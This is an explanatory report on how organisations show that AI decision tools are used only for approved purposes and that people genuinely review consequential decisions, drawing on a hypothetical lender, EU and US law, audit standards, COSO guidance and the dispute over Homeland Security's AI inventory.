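# Showing that AI tools are used only for approved purposes and that people review consequential decisions

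## What a company has to show, and how auditors test it

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance payout or a benefit. Decisions like these, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, are called consequential decisions. Regulators, customers and certification bodies increasingly expect an organisation that uses such a tool to prove that staff use it only for purposes the organisation has approved, and that a person reviews its output before a consequential decision takes effect. The evidence can include written policies, technical settings, logs, review records, statistics, tests of the reviewers and certificates, which differ considerably in what they can prove.

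The usual terms for the parties come from the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The burden of proof discussed here falls mostly on deployers, who know how their staff work but often know little about how the tool works internally.

### A lender and its tool

A hypothetical lender that makes personal loans has bought a tool that reads each application and recommends approving or declining it. The lender handles 12,000 applications a quarter. The tool recommends declining 3,000 of them, and six reviewers decide those, at 500 each, or about eight per working day. The lender approves the other 9,000 on the tool's recommendation. It has not approved the tool for setting interest rates, for marketing or for business loans.

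### Two claims that can come apart

The claim of limited use can be true while the claim of human review is false. This would happen if the tool handled only personal loan applications but the six reviewers confirmed every decline without opening the file. The reverse is also possible. The reviewers might read every file with care and overturn the tool's recommendations when they are wrong, while a colleague in marketing exports those recommendations each month to choose who gets a credit card offer. All 3,000 reviews would be genuine, but the lender would still be using the tool for something it never approved, and evidence about the reviews would not reveal the export.

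The claims also call for different kinds of proof, although this is a point of logic and not a requirement of any standard. To show limited use, a company has to show that no unapproved use occurred, so the evidence has to come from the places where such use would leave a trace, such as the list of people with access or the other systems that receive the tool's output. An auditor testing whether people properly reviewed all 3,000 cases needs a full list of the cases and some evidence of the quality of each review.

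Legislation sometimes gives the same person the tasks of overseeing an AI system's operation and ensuring that it is used only for approved purposes. Recital 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for systems designed so that people can oversee how they function and ensure that they are "used as intended". But a loan reviewer sees one application at a time and cannot check whether the marketing department's exports are an approved use.

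"Purpose" has two meanings here. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider designed the tool. Under the definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* quotes, it includes the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The approved purpose is the use that the deploying company has authorised in writing, including the users, data, decisions and limits. The lender's staff would break the lender's own rules by using the tool for business loans, even though the provider may well sell it for that use too. It is worse for the lender to approve a use that the provider never designed the tool for, because that use is wrong even if the approval record is in order.

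Human review means that a person examines an AI output before it takes effect and has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome. A company's records can look complete even when one of those conditions is missing. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes workflows in which a policy keeps a person "in the loop" but the reviewer has little time, information or practical power, so the review becomes "an evidentiary label". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. The paper judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a company that proves a reviewer looked at all 3,000 declines must still show that the review reduced harm.

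### Who asks for proof, and from what date

Legislators changed several of the relevant laws in 2025 and 2026, and many summaries still give the old dates.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy of staff) | Applies since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (human oversight; use according to instructions) | Not yet. From 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
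| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 (solely automated decisions) | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D (the same subject) | Applies since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | In force since 1 January 2026; businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Not yet. Covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
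| California Senate Bill 947 (dismissal and discipline of workers) | Not yet. From 1 July 2027 |

The AI Act covers the two claims with separate duties. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. The second requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people. Deployers must also monitor the system, a duty that financial institutions can meet by following the governance rules of financial services law. Financial institutions have no such alternative for the duties in the first two paragraphs.

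Article 14 concerns the design of the system, so it applies mainly to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends. The article goes further only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, it forbids a deployer to act until two people have separately confirmed the result. Read literally, neither article requires the lender to have a person decide each decline before it takes effect, though this is an inference from the wording and no ruling settles it. If it is right, a lender that tells its customers "a person decides every decline" has promised more than the Act requires, and an auditor will hold it to that promise.

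The December 2027 date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards were late, according to its preamble. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026. This almost certainly includes the lender's tool, since the law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's guidelines treat any system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever else it does. An exemption in the amendment matters more to the lender than the delay. A system already on the market or in service before the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly from then on. If the provider leaves the design alone, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to the lender's use of this tool. The only AI Act duty in the table that already applies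 is the literacy duty, which requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

Data protection law works differently, because human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. That article covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. According to DLA Piper, EU data protection authorities count human involvement only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The 3,000 declines therefore fall under Article 22 unless their reviews meet that standard. The 9,000 approvals have no reviewer, so the EU lender needs one of three grounds for them: the applicant's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or authorisation by law.

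Until February the UK had the same three conditions. It has since dropped them except where sensitive data such as health information is involved (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, 2026). A UK lender can now let the tool decide alone if it tells applicants so and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain meaningful human intervention. The change does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The UK regulator consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026. Whether a company owes these safeguards now depends on the regulator's test of what makes human involvement meaningful.

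The California Privacy Protection Agency also applies its rules to technology, including AI, that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside the rules, according to the test quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The rules cover less of consumer lending than Wilson (2025) suggests in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, which includes granting or denying lending services among the covered decisions. California's privacy statute exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that includes most of what applicants put in a loan application.

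Careful review does not exempt the lender from Colorado's law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects its outcome, and it lists recommending as one way to do so. Lending is one of the fields it covers. A consumer who gets an adverse decision may ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limits and the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". That last condition is the hardest to prove, since agreement with the tool looks the same on paper whether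 or not the reviewer thought about it. The review also takes place after the decision and on request, so the lender's routine of reviewing declines beforehand would not by itself meet the requirement.

The same bill gives companies a reason to document limits on use. A chatbot falls outside its definition of decision-making technology if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. A tool that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review is also excluded. The lender's tool could qualify for that exclusion if it only summarised applications, but its recommendation brings it within the definition.

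The Colorado law replaced a broader 2024 AI act that never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). California's SB 947 has been law since 30 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). It would apply to the lender only as an employer, because it bars firing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026).

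Customers often ask about a company's AI tools before any regulator does. A bank that buys the lender's loans may want to know how the lender made the decisions behind them, and the lender will have its own questions for the company that sold it the tool. DLA Piper suggests that buyers of such tools ask whether they can reconstruct the path to a decision, whether the system records overrides and the reasons for them, and who can pause the system and how quickly. Certification bodies also assess companies, usually against a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI.

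### Design and operation of a control

An auditor breaks a claim down into controls, which are rules, technical settings or routines, each meant to prevent or detect a particular failure. The lender has at least two controls: a setting that rejects any application without the code for a personal loan, and a routine that sends every recommended decline to a reviewer.

Auditors test each control for design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if staff carried it out as described, and operating effectiveness, which is whether staff did carry it out that way over a period. If the reviewers' screen shows only the tool's recommendation and the applicant's name, the control fails on design, because even a diligent reviewer could not spot a wrong decline. If the screen shows everything, but a manager confirms 400 declines in one batch while two reviewers are ill in the last week of the quarter,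 the design is fine but the control fails on operation. An auditor can often judge the design in a day from documents and a demonstration, but judging operation takes evidence from the whole quarter.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, distinguishes between failures of design and failures of operation in its standard on internal control over financial reporting. A control fails in operation when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. By that test, a control is deficient if the reviewer needs a manager's permission to overturn the tool, however carefully she reads. The standard concerns accounts, so applying it to AI is an analogy, but a close one, because a reviewer checking a tool's recommendation does much the same job as a manager checking a payment.

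### The four procedures

The same PCAOB standard ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence each ordinarily produces, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance.

In an inquiry, the auditor asks a reviewer how she decides a case, and she might answer that she reads the whole application and checks the income figures. The auditor needs this conversation to learn how the process is supposed to run, but the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. In an observation, the auditor sits beside the reviewer and watches her work for a morning. This shows the actual screen and pace of work, but only for that morning and with an auditor present.

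Inspection lets the auditor check any week of the quarter by reading the review notes, timestamps, access lists and tool settings. But these records show only what a person or system wrote down, and the PCAOB warned auditors in 2013 that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review worked.

In reperformance, the auditor repeats the control independently and compares the results. To test the technical setting, the auditor submits a business loan application and checks whether the tool rejects it. This is easy and close to conclusive on the point tested. To test a human review, the auditor applies the lender's credit policy to the application the reviewer assessed and checks whether the reviewer reached the same decision.

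Even reperformance, the strongest test on the list, can fail to detect unread reviews when the control is a judgement. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 recommended declines, or 5%, are wrong. A reviewer who confirms all of them without reading them will still agree with a careful auditor 95% of the time. If the auditor draws 40 cases at random, the sample will contain two wrong declines on average, but there is about a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that it will contain none and the unread reviews will pass.

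Two statistics help describe what reviewers do. The override rate is the share of reviewed AI recommendations that reviewers changed, and the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they detected and corrected. If the six reviewers changed 60 of the 150 wrong recommendations and 30 right ones, the override rate is 90 out of 3,000, or 3%, and the catch rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The lender can calculate its override rate from its own records, but calculating the catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody has that list. A tester can address this with planted errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations put among a reviewer's cases to see whether the reviewer notices them.

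### Why the list comes before the sample

Auditors rarely test all 3,000 cases. They ask for a list and test a sample from it, so the list is also evidence that somebody has to check.

Suppose the lender gives the auditor a list of 2,880 reviewed declines. The auditor samples 40, and each has a reviewer's name, a reason and a plausible timestamp. But the tool's log contains 3,000 recommended declines. The missing 120 came in over a holiday weekend, when a setting released declines automatically after 48 hours without a review. Checking all 2,880 cases on the lender's list would not have revealed them. The PCAOB's standard on sampling likewise says that, when testing accounts, an auditor who samples the recorded items cannot find the omitted ones.

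The auditor can avoid this problem by counting cases from a source that the people under review did not produce. For the lender, that could be the tool's log or, better, the decline letters sent to applicants, because a letter exists whether or not anyone reviewed the case. The auditor picks a sample of letters and looks for the review record for each one.

The problem is harder with limited use. A register of approved uses omits the unapproved ones, so an auditor who samples from it can confirm that each approved use has its paperwork but will learn nothing about the marketing export. The auditor has to start from a broader list, such as every account that can open the tool and every system that receives its output. Even that list would miss a screenshot or a retyped figure.

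### Who the auditor is

"We have been audited" can mean at least four things, and they carry different weight.

Internal auditors work for the company or a firm it hires, and normally report to the company's board or audit committee. They know the business and can come back every month, so they are well placed to find the 48-hour setting. Outsiders may still discount their findings, because the company pays the auditors and usually keeps their reports private. In a certification audit, an outside body checks the company's system for managing AI against a standard and issues a certificate. Its auditors may test a few decisions, but the certificate covers only the management system, not the declines in any particular quarter.

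An assurance engagement can be much more specific. An independent practitioner, usually an accounting firm, examines a stated claim against stated criteria and publishes a conclusion for other people to rely on. The lender might commission one on the claim "a reviewer decided every recommended decline between 1 July and 30 September". International standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, from limited assurance, which rests on less testing and has a more cautiously worded conclusion. A customer who receives such a report should check which level it provides and how the claim is worded, because the company usually chooses the claim. The lender's claim, for example, does not cover the 9,000 approvals or the use of the tool in marketing.

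In a regulatory examination, the authority chooses the questions and can compel answers. It may start from complaints by applicants the lender declined, a list the lender did not compile. Under the European Union's July amendments, the European Commission's AI Office may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and record their answers, order access to the AI system itself and appoint outside auditors for the systems it supervises directly. A regulated lender would more often face its national financial supervisor. In Colorado, only the attorney general will enforce the new law. If a violation looks curable, the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to cure it, though a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that grace period.

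## Written records of what each tool is approved for

Companies usually spread their rules on AI use over five documents. A register lists each AI tool and what the company uses it for. An approval record shows who authorised a particular use, when, on what evidence and under what conditions. The acceptable use policy sets rules for all staff, such as which tools they may use and what data they may enter. An impact assessment describes the harm a use could do and the company's measures against it. The provider's instructions for use set out the tool's intended purpose and known limits.

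The required contents of an impact assessment depend on the rule that calls for it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, gives a detailed list. It requires US federal agencies to complete an assessment for their riskier uses of AI. The assessment must cover the intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. A private lender does not have to follow the memorandum but can use its list.

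The five documents have to agree. An approval should lie within the provider's instructions, and the acceptable use policy should forbid any use that hasn't been approved. An auditor can check this before opening any logs. Suppose the lender's register limits its tool to personal loans, but its policy lets staff use "approved tools for lending decisions". A business loan officer could then follow the policy and still use the tool for a purpose the register doesn't allow, which an auditor would treat as a failure of design.

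Each use needs its own entry, even when one tool has several uses. If a company's staff use the same chatbot to draft letters and to rank job applicants, the two uses carry very different risks, but a single entry reading "chatbot, approved" would cover both. US federal agencies already organize their AI inventories by use.

Written records are mainly evidence of design, and none of the five documents proves what staff did. If their dates are reliable, they can prove that the company set limits before a use began. Minutes of the meeting that approved the use are better evidence than an undated form, which someone may have filled in just before the audit.

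### Making a purpose testable

Suppose the lender's first register entry reads "Supports lending staff". That description covers both setting interest rates and deciding business loans. An auditor could not find a breach of an entry this broad, and so could not confirm that staff had complied with it.

To make the entry testable, the lender has to replace each vague word with something a stranger could check. "Supports" becomes "recommends approving or declining", "lending" becomes "personal loans", and "staff" becomes a list of accounts. The lender then adds what the phrase left out, including the data, the forbidden uses and the required review.

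| Field | The lender's entry | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Loan application tool, version 4.2, from an outside provider | Staff use another version |
| Approved purpose | Recommending approval or decline of personal loan applications, and nothing else | The tool assesses a business loan |
| Users | The six loan reviewers and their manager, listed by account | A marketing account opens the tool |
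| Data | Application form, proof of income, credit bureau report; no health data | Someone uploads a medical letter |
| Decisions affected | Approval or decline of a personal loan, about 12,000 a quarter | The output appears in a file on an interest rate |
| Forbidden uses | Setting interest rates, marketing, business loans, exporting recommendations to other systems | A mailing list contains the tool's recommendations |
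| Owner | The head of personal lending, by name, with authority to suspend the tool | The named owner left in August |
| Required review | A reviewer reads the whole application and decides each recommended decline before the letter goes out. No decline takes effect through the passing of time. Approvals need no review; the legal department has recorded the ground for this | A decline letter predates the reviewer's decision |
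| Provider's instructions | Edition of 2 May 2026. They cover personal loans and warn that the tool reads handwriting poorly | Reviewers have never seen the warning |
| Impact assessment | Completed on 29 May 2026 and reviewed by a risk manager outside the lending department | The reviewer helped to choose the tool |
| Controlled settings | Model version, prompt, threshold for recommending a decline | The threshold changes without a recorded approval |
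| Approval | Risk committee, 15 June 2026. Valid from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027 | Staff still use the tool in July 2027 without a new approval |
| Triggers for re-approval | A new product, user group or data source; a change to a controlled setting; new instructions from the provider; a relevant change in the law | The provider updates the model and nobody reassesses it |

No standard prescribes this exact list. The approval needs the words "and nothing else" because staff might otherwise assume that any use not explicitly forbidden is allowed. Listing forbidden uses is still useful because it gives an auditor specific places to check, such as the marketing department's mailing lists. Under the rule against declines that take effect just because time has passed, the 48-hour release setting described earlier would clearly breach the lender's own approval.

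Real entries are often less specific about limits. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, describes a language model that summarises tips from the public for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and recommends a case category for each. The model may recommend only categories from a predefined list, which is a testable limit. The public entry also gives the vendor, the starting date and the source of the training data, but it gives no owner, forbidden use, expiry date or reason for the label "not high-impact".

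### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The most detailed recent guidance on such records comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five American associations, mostly of accountants and auditors. Many companies use its 2013 framework to assess their financial controls. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026), COSO's voluntary guidance, applies that framework to AI that produces text, images or code. COSO notes that the guidance's principles often apply to other kinds of AI, so the lender could use it even if its tool were a conventional scoring model.

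COSO wants every tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. The acceptable use policy should list prohibited data and limit uses that may be unfair or unlawful, such as in employment decisions. For each use, the company should state what is and isn't acceptable, who the intended users are, and any legal or contractual requirements. The inventory should cover planned as well as active uses, and the company should run periodic scans or surveys to find tools that staff adopted without permission.

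COSO's own sample entry falls short of this. The entry, for a tool that extracts data from invoices, gives the owner, objective, data sources, model, deployment and criticality. But it names a department, "AP Ops", as the owner, and it does not list intended users or unacceptable uses. A company that copied the sample could not use its inventory to show whether anyone had misused the tool.

The guidance is stronger on changes. COSO treats prompts, thresholds and the document collections that a model searches as controlled settings, with a version history, recorded approvals and a way to restore the previous version. For the lender, lowering the threshold for recommending a decline could turn hundreds of approvals into declines overnight, even though the approved purpose stayed the same. In one of COSO's examples, a tool posts accounting entries automatically if its confidence exceeds a set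 threshold. More than one party must approve any change to that threshold, evidence of the change must be logged, and a sample of later entries must be checked for accuracy. COSO also separates the power to change settings from the power to approve or review outputs, so the lender's reviewers should not be able to adjust the threshold that determines their workload.

An appendix lists risks, controls, metrics and typical evidence for eight types of AI capability. The lender's tool spans at least three of them:

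- It reads application documents, which COSO treats as data extraction. The controls include human review wherever the tool has low confidence in a field, and a second reviewer before the company accepts a new document template.
- It recommends declines, which falls under judgement and forecasting. COSO requires qualified reviewers for all material outputs, citations, and a record of any disagreement between reviewers. The memo behind a decision should give the sources, the model version and the known limitations.
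- The lender approves 9,000 applications on its recommendation alone, which resembles automated transaction processing. There COSO recommends that staff periodically redo some of the work by hand and attach a reason to each override.

One metric for judgement tools is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off. The lender would score 100% if its reviewers signed all 3,000 declines without opening a file. Citations and reasons for overrides are better evidence, because someone has to look at the case to produce them. But a reviewer who never disagrees with the tool leaves no override reasons to inspect.

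COSO also distinguishes between relying on an AI output and only using it. In its example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI output. If the manager redoes the matching for some or all of the items and documents the result, the manager is not relying on the AI. When a company relies on the output, COSO expects it to document the prompt, settings and model version, justify its samples, show how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence of the control. A company that only uses the output may keep fewer records.

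The definition concerns controls over financial reporting, so it applies to loan decisions only by analogy. A reviewer who confirms a decline from the recommendation alone would be relying on the tool, while one who works through the application would not. The lender has committed in its register entry to having reviewers work through the application. If they look only at the recommendation, the entry is false and the lender has too little evidence on file.

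### When the purpose changes

Suppose that the marketing department, instead of quietly exporting the tool's recommendations, asks for permission to use them in choosing who gets a credit card offer. The owner should not decide this alone, because the risk committee approved the original use and may have relied on the ban on marketing when it did so. The committee would have to reopen most of the file:

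- whether the provider's instructions cover marketing at all
- whether data protection law allows the lender to reuse data that people supplied to get a loan
- whether the tool works for this purpose, since the lender tested it on people applying for loans
- who would review the results, since no loan reviewer sees the mailing list

If the committee agrees, the lender should write a new entry with its own owner and expiry date, and keep the old one unchanged. An auditor examining a decision from August needs to know what the lender had approved in August.

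OMB treats a significant change in the context, scope or intended purpose of a use as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Agencies must set reassessment requirements for such changes in their impact assessments. COSO wants reassessment before a change affects operations, including changes the vendor makes. Neither requires approvals to expire, but an expiry date is a sensible addition because a change leads to reassessment only if somebody notices it.

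Pressure to reuse tools can undermine limits on what each tool is approved for. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), a directive that took effect in September instructs DHS to share its custom-built models and their use cases across the department and the government. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that another office could take a model reviewed for one mission and use it for a different one, where the original privacy analysis may not hold. A company has the same problem when a second department borrows a tool because it is "already approved".

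In the EU, changing a tool's purpose can also change the company's legal role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations and takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of conformity with the Act before the system goes into use.

One is putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. The lender would do this by offering the tool to loan brokers under its own brand. Another is substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed. Retraining the tool on data about the lender's own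 customers could qualify. It is less clear whether using an unaltered tool to set interest rates would qualify, and a court is unlikely to settle this before the duties for credit tools begin in December 2027.

The remaining situation, which is the easiest to enter by accident, arises when a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. If the lender approved an ordinary office chatbot for assessing whether individual applicants can repay a loan, the lender would become the provider of a high-risk credit system. The outcome is less clear if one reviewer pasted applications into the chatbot against company policy. The lender would have a better argument that it had not changed the purpose if its policy clearly prohibited such use and it enforced the ban, though this is an inference from the text.

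The original provider must normally give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the lender with all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them. The lender should therefore file the instructions and terms that applied on the day of approval with the approval record.

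Not every unapproved use shifts these duties. The Act's high-risk category for credit covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, so using the chatbot to assess loans to companies would probably not make the lender a provider. That use would still breach the lender's own rules if nobody had approved it.

### The dispute over Homeland Security's register

Companies write their own registers, and the people who write them often have something to gain from how they classify each tool. US government agencies, for example, classify their own uses of AI under M-25-21. Uses they label "high-impact" must go through testing, an impact assessment and monitoring, and the agency must provide operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. Other uses are exempt,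 so the label can determine whether most of the records about a use exist.

A use is high-impact if the AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to credit. Under the memorandum, certain uses are presumed high-impact, including many in law enforcement and immigration, but an agency can determine in writing that a use is not. The inventory that DHS published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department justified most of those 46 determinations on the grounds that the tool only supported a decision.

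DHS gave its fullest explanation under the previous administration, when an earlier memorandum applied a similar test. It appears in *AI at DHS* (2024), by Eric Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer. Surveillance towers along the border use AI to distinguish people from objects of a similar shape, and border agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act. Hysen concluded that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision affecting rights, but said this would change if the model predicted whether someone belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts dispatched agents without human review. Because of the public interest, Hysen still told the border agency to meet the minimum safeguards for the towers.

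DHS makes a similar case for ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses to find addresses in criminal records and warrants. In its *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry, the department argues that the tool produces only address data, that officers review and validate that data, and that enforcement decisions rest on the full investigation.

Critics reject the premise that a person can review an output without being influenced by it. Froude (2026), a research analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that an AI system has already filtered what to flag and what to ignore before anyone sees the result. Border agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the towers' alerts determine where they go. Froude concludes that the alerts are a principal basis for sending them. Just Security raised a related objection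 to tools that DHS had earlier exempted because a human reviews their output. It argued that the information may still feed into an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results.

The wording of the OMB memorandum supports the critics on one point. Under it, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the presence of a reviewer does not by itself settle the classification. But Froude's broader argument overreaches. If every output that an official has read counts as a principal basis, the word "principal" no longer excludes anything. In its entry on ELITE, DHS relies on the tool's narrow output as well as human review.

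It is more useful to ask whether the reviewer has independent evidence and uses it. A border agent who receives an alert can check whether the image shows a person or a bush. With ELITE, an officer can catch a wrongly extracted address only by opening the original record, and a missed error could send officers to the wrong home. The inventory entry mentions validation but doesn't include how often officers check the source or how many errors they find. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the classification is right.

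The department has not always treated human review as enough for an exemption. In 2024 it classified Hurricane Score as rights-impacting, even though officers considered the score as one factor among many. The tool estimated the risk that a person released from immigration detention would stop complying with monitoring. Hysen reports that the resulting review found that the score had not been tested enough for bias. Further tests found no meaningful variation in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. DHS might never have run those tests if it had exempted the tool because officers made the final decision.

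Some changes to the DHS AI inventory made it harder to check. In July 2026, FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared a revised version with the one from January. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about risk management. Bowman said that after a downgrade "the file gets thinner". ICE had moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the safeguards, although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. A translation tool for immigration interviews was in use for about a year before the inventory listed it as deployed. Not every change reduced scrutiny. DHS gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database, raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and retired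 Hurricane Score.

In an earlier review of DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were really AI.

Other agencies use similar reasoning. ACF Horizons, a federal tool that extracts data about separated families from scanned notices, lost its "safety-impacting" label. FedScoop quotes a justification with almost the same "principal basis" wording as the one for ELITE. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

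The lender could likewise classify its tool as low-risk because a person decides every decline, and then skip the impact assessment that would have examined whether those reviews work. Colorado's new law leaves less room for this because it can cover tools that only recommend. Under any law, the lender can make its classification easier to check by having someone outside the lending department approve it and by keeping every earlier version. It should also follow Hysen's example and write down which facts would change the classification, such as reviewers confirming declines without opening the application.

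Exceptions need to be recorded in the same way. The September directive lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Bowman objected in FedScoop that the directive provides for no independent review, public notice or expiry date. M-25-21 is stricter about waivers of its own safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer must justify each one in writing, recertify it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. If the lender's head of personal lending can lift the ban on marketing use with an email, the register entry proves very little, so an auditor should request the list of exceptions along with the register.

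## Technical settings that keep a tool within its purpose

The lender's register entry forbids using its loan tool for business loans, interest rates or marketing. A written rule cannot stop an employee who ignores it or has never read it, so the lender also needs settings that block those uses. An auditor can test these settings by reperformance. However, each setting covers only one route to the tool or its output, and some work only if a language model follows its instructions.

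### Where a company can enforce a limit

The most basic setting is the list of accounts that can open the tool. If only the six loan reviewers and their manager are on it, the marketing department cannot log in. The list needs upkeep, because people who change jobs often keep their old permissions. It also cannot stop a reviewer with legitimate access from using the tool for an unapproved purpose, such as reviewing a business loan.

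Data permissions control what the tool can read. The lender can restrict the tool's account to the folder of personal loan applications, so that it cannot open business loan files or the main customer database. A user could still upload a document from somewhere else. If the tool has wider access than a user does, that user might also obtain records through it that she could not open herself. Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

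Some tools can also act, for example by sending a letter or changing a record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers data, from action control, which covers what a system may infer, which tools it may call and what it may do. The lender could limit its loan tool to one action, writing a recommendation to the loan file. The tool could not then set an interest rate, but an employee could still charge a higher rate because of the recommendation.

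Output restrictions limit where the tool's results can go. The lender can switch off the export function and let only the loan file system receive recommendations, which would end the marketing department's monthly export. In one of COSO's examples, an AI assistant puts undisclosed financial forecasts into a draft letter to shareholders. The company then blocks unpublished figures unless the investor relations team has validated them. Output restrictions are weakest against people who are entitled to see the result, because they can retype it.

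A gateway is a server that a company uses to route its requests to AI models. It can check which person and application sent a request, refuse models that the company hasn't approved, and keep a record. It is useful only if the company also blocks direct access to the models, for instance by storing the access keys for outside models only on the gateway. Even then, it misses AI features inside other software and AI use on employees' own phones. The lender's loan tool comes from an outside provider and may call its model from the provider's servers, in which case those requests never reach the lender's gateway.

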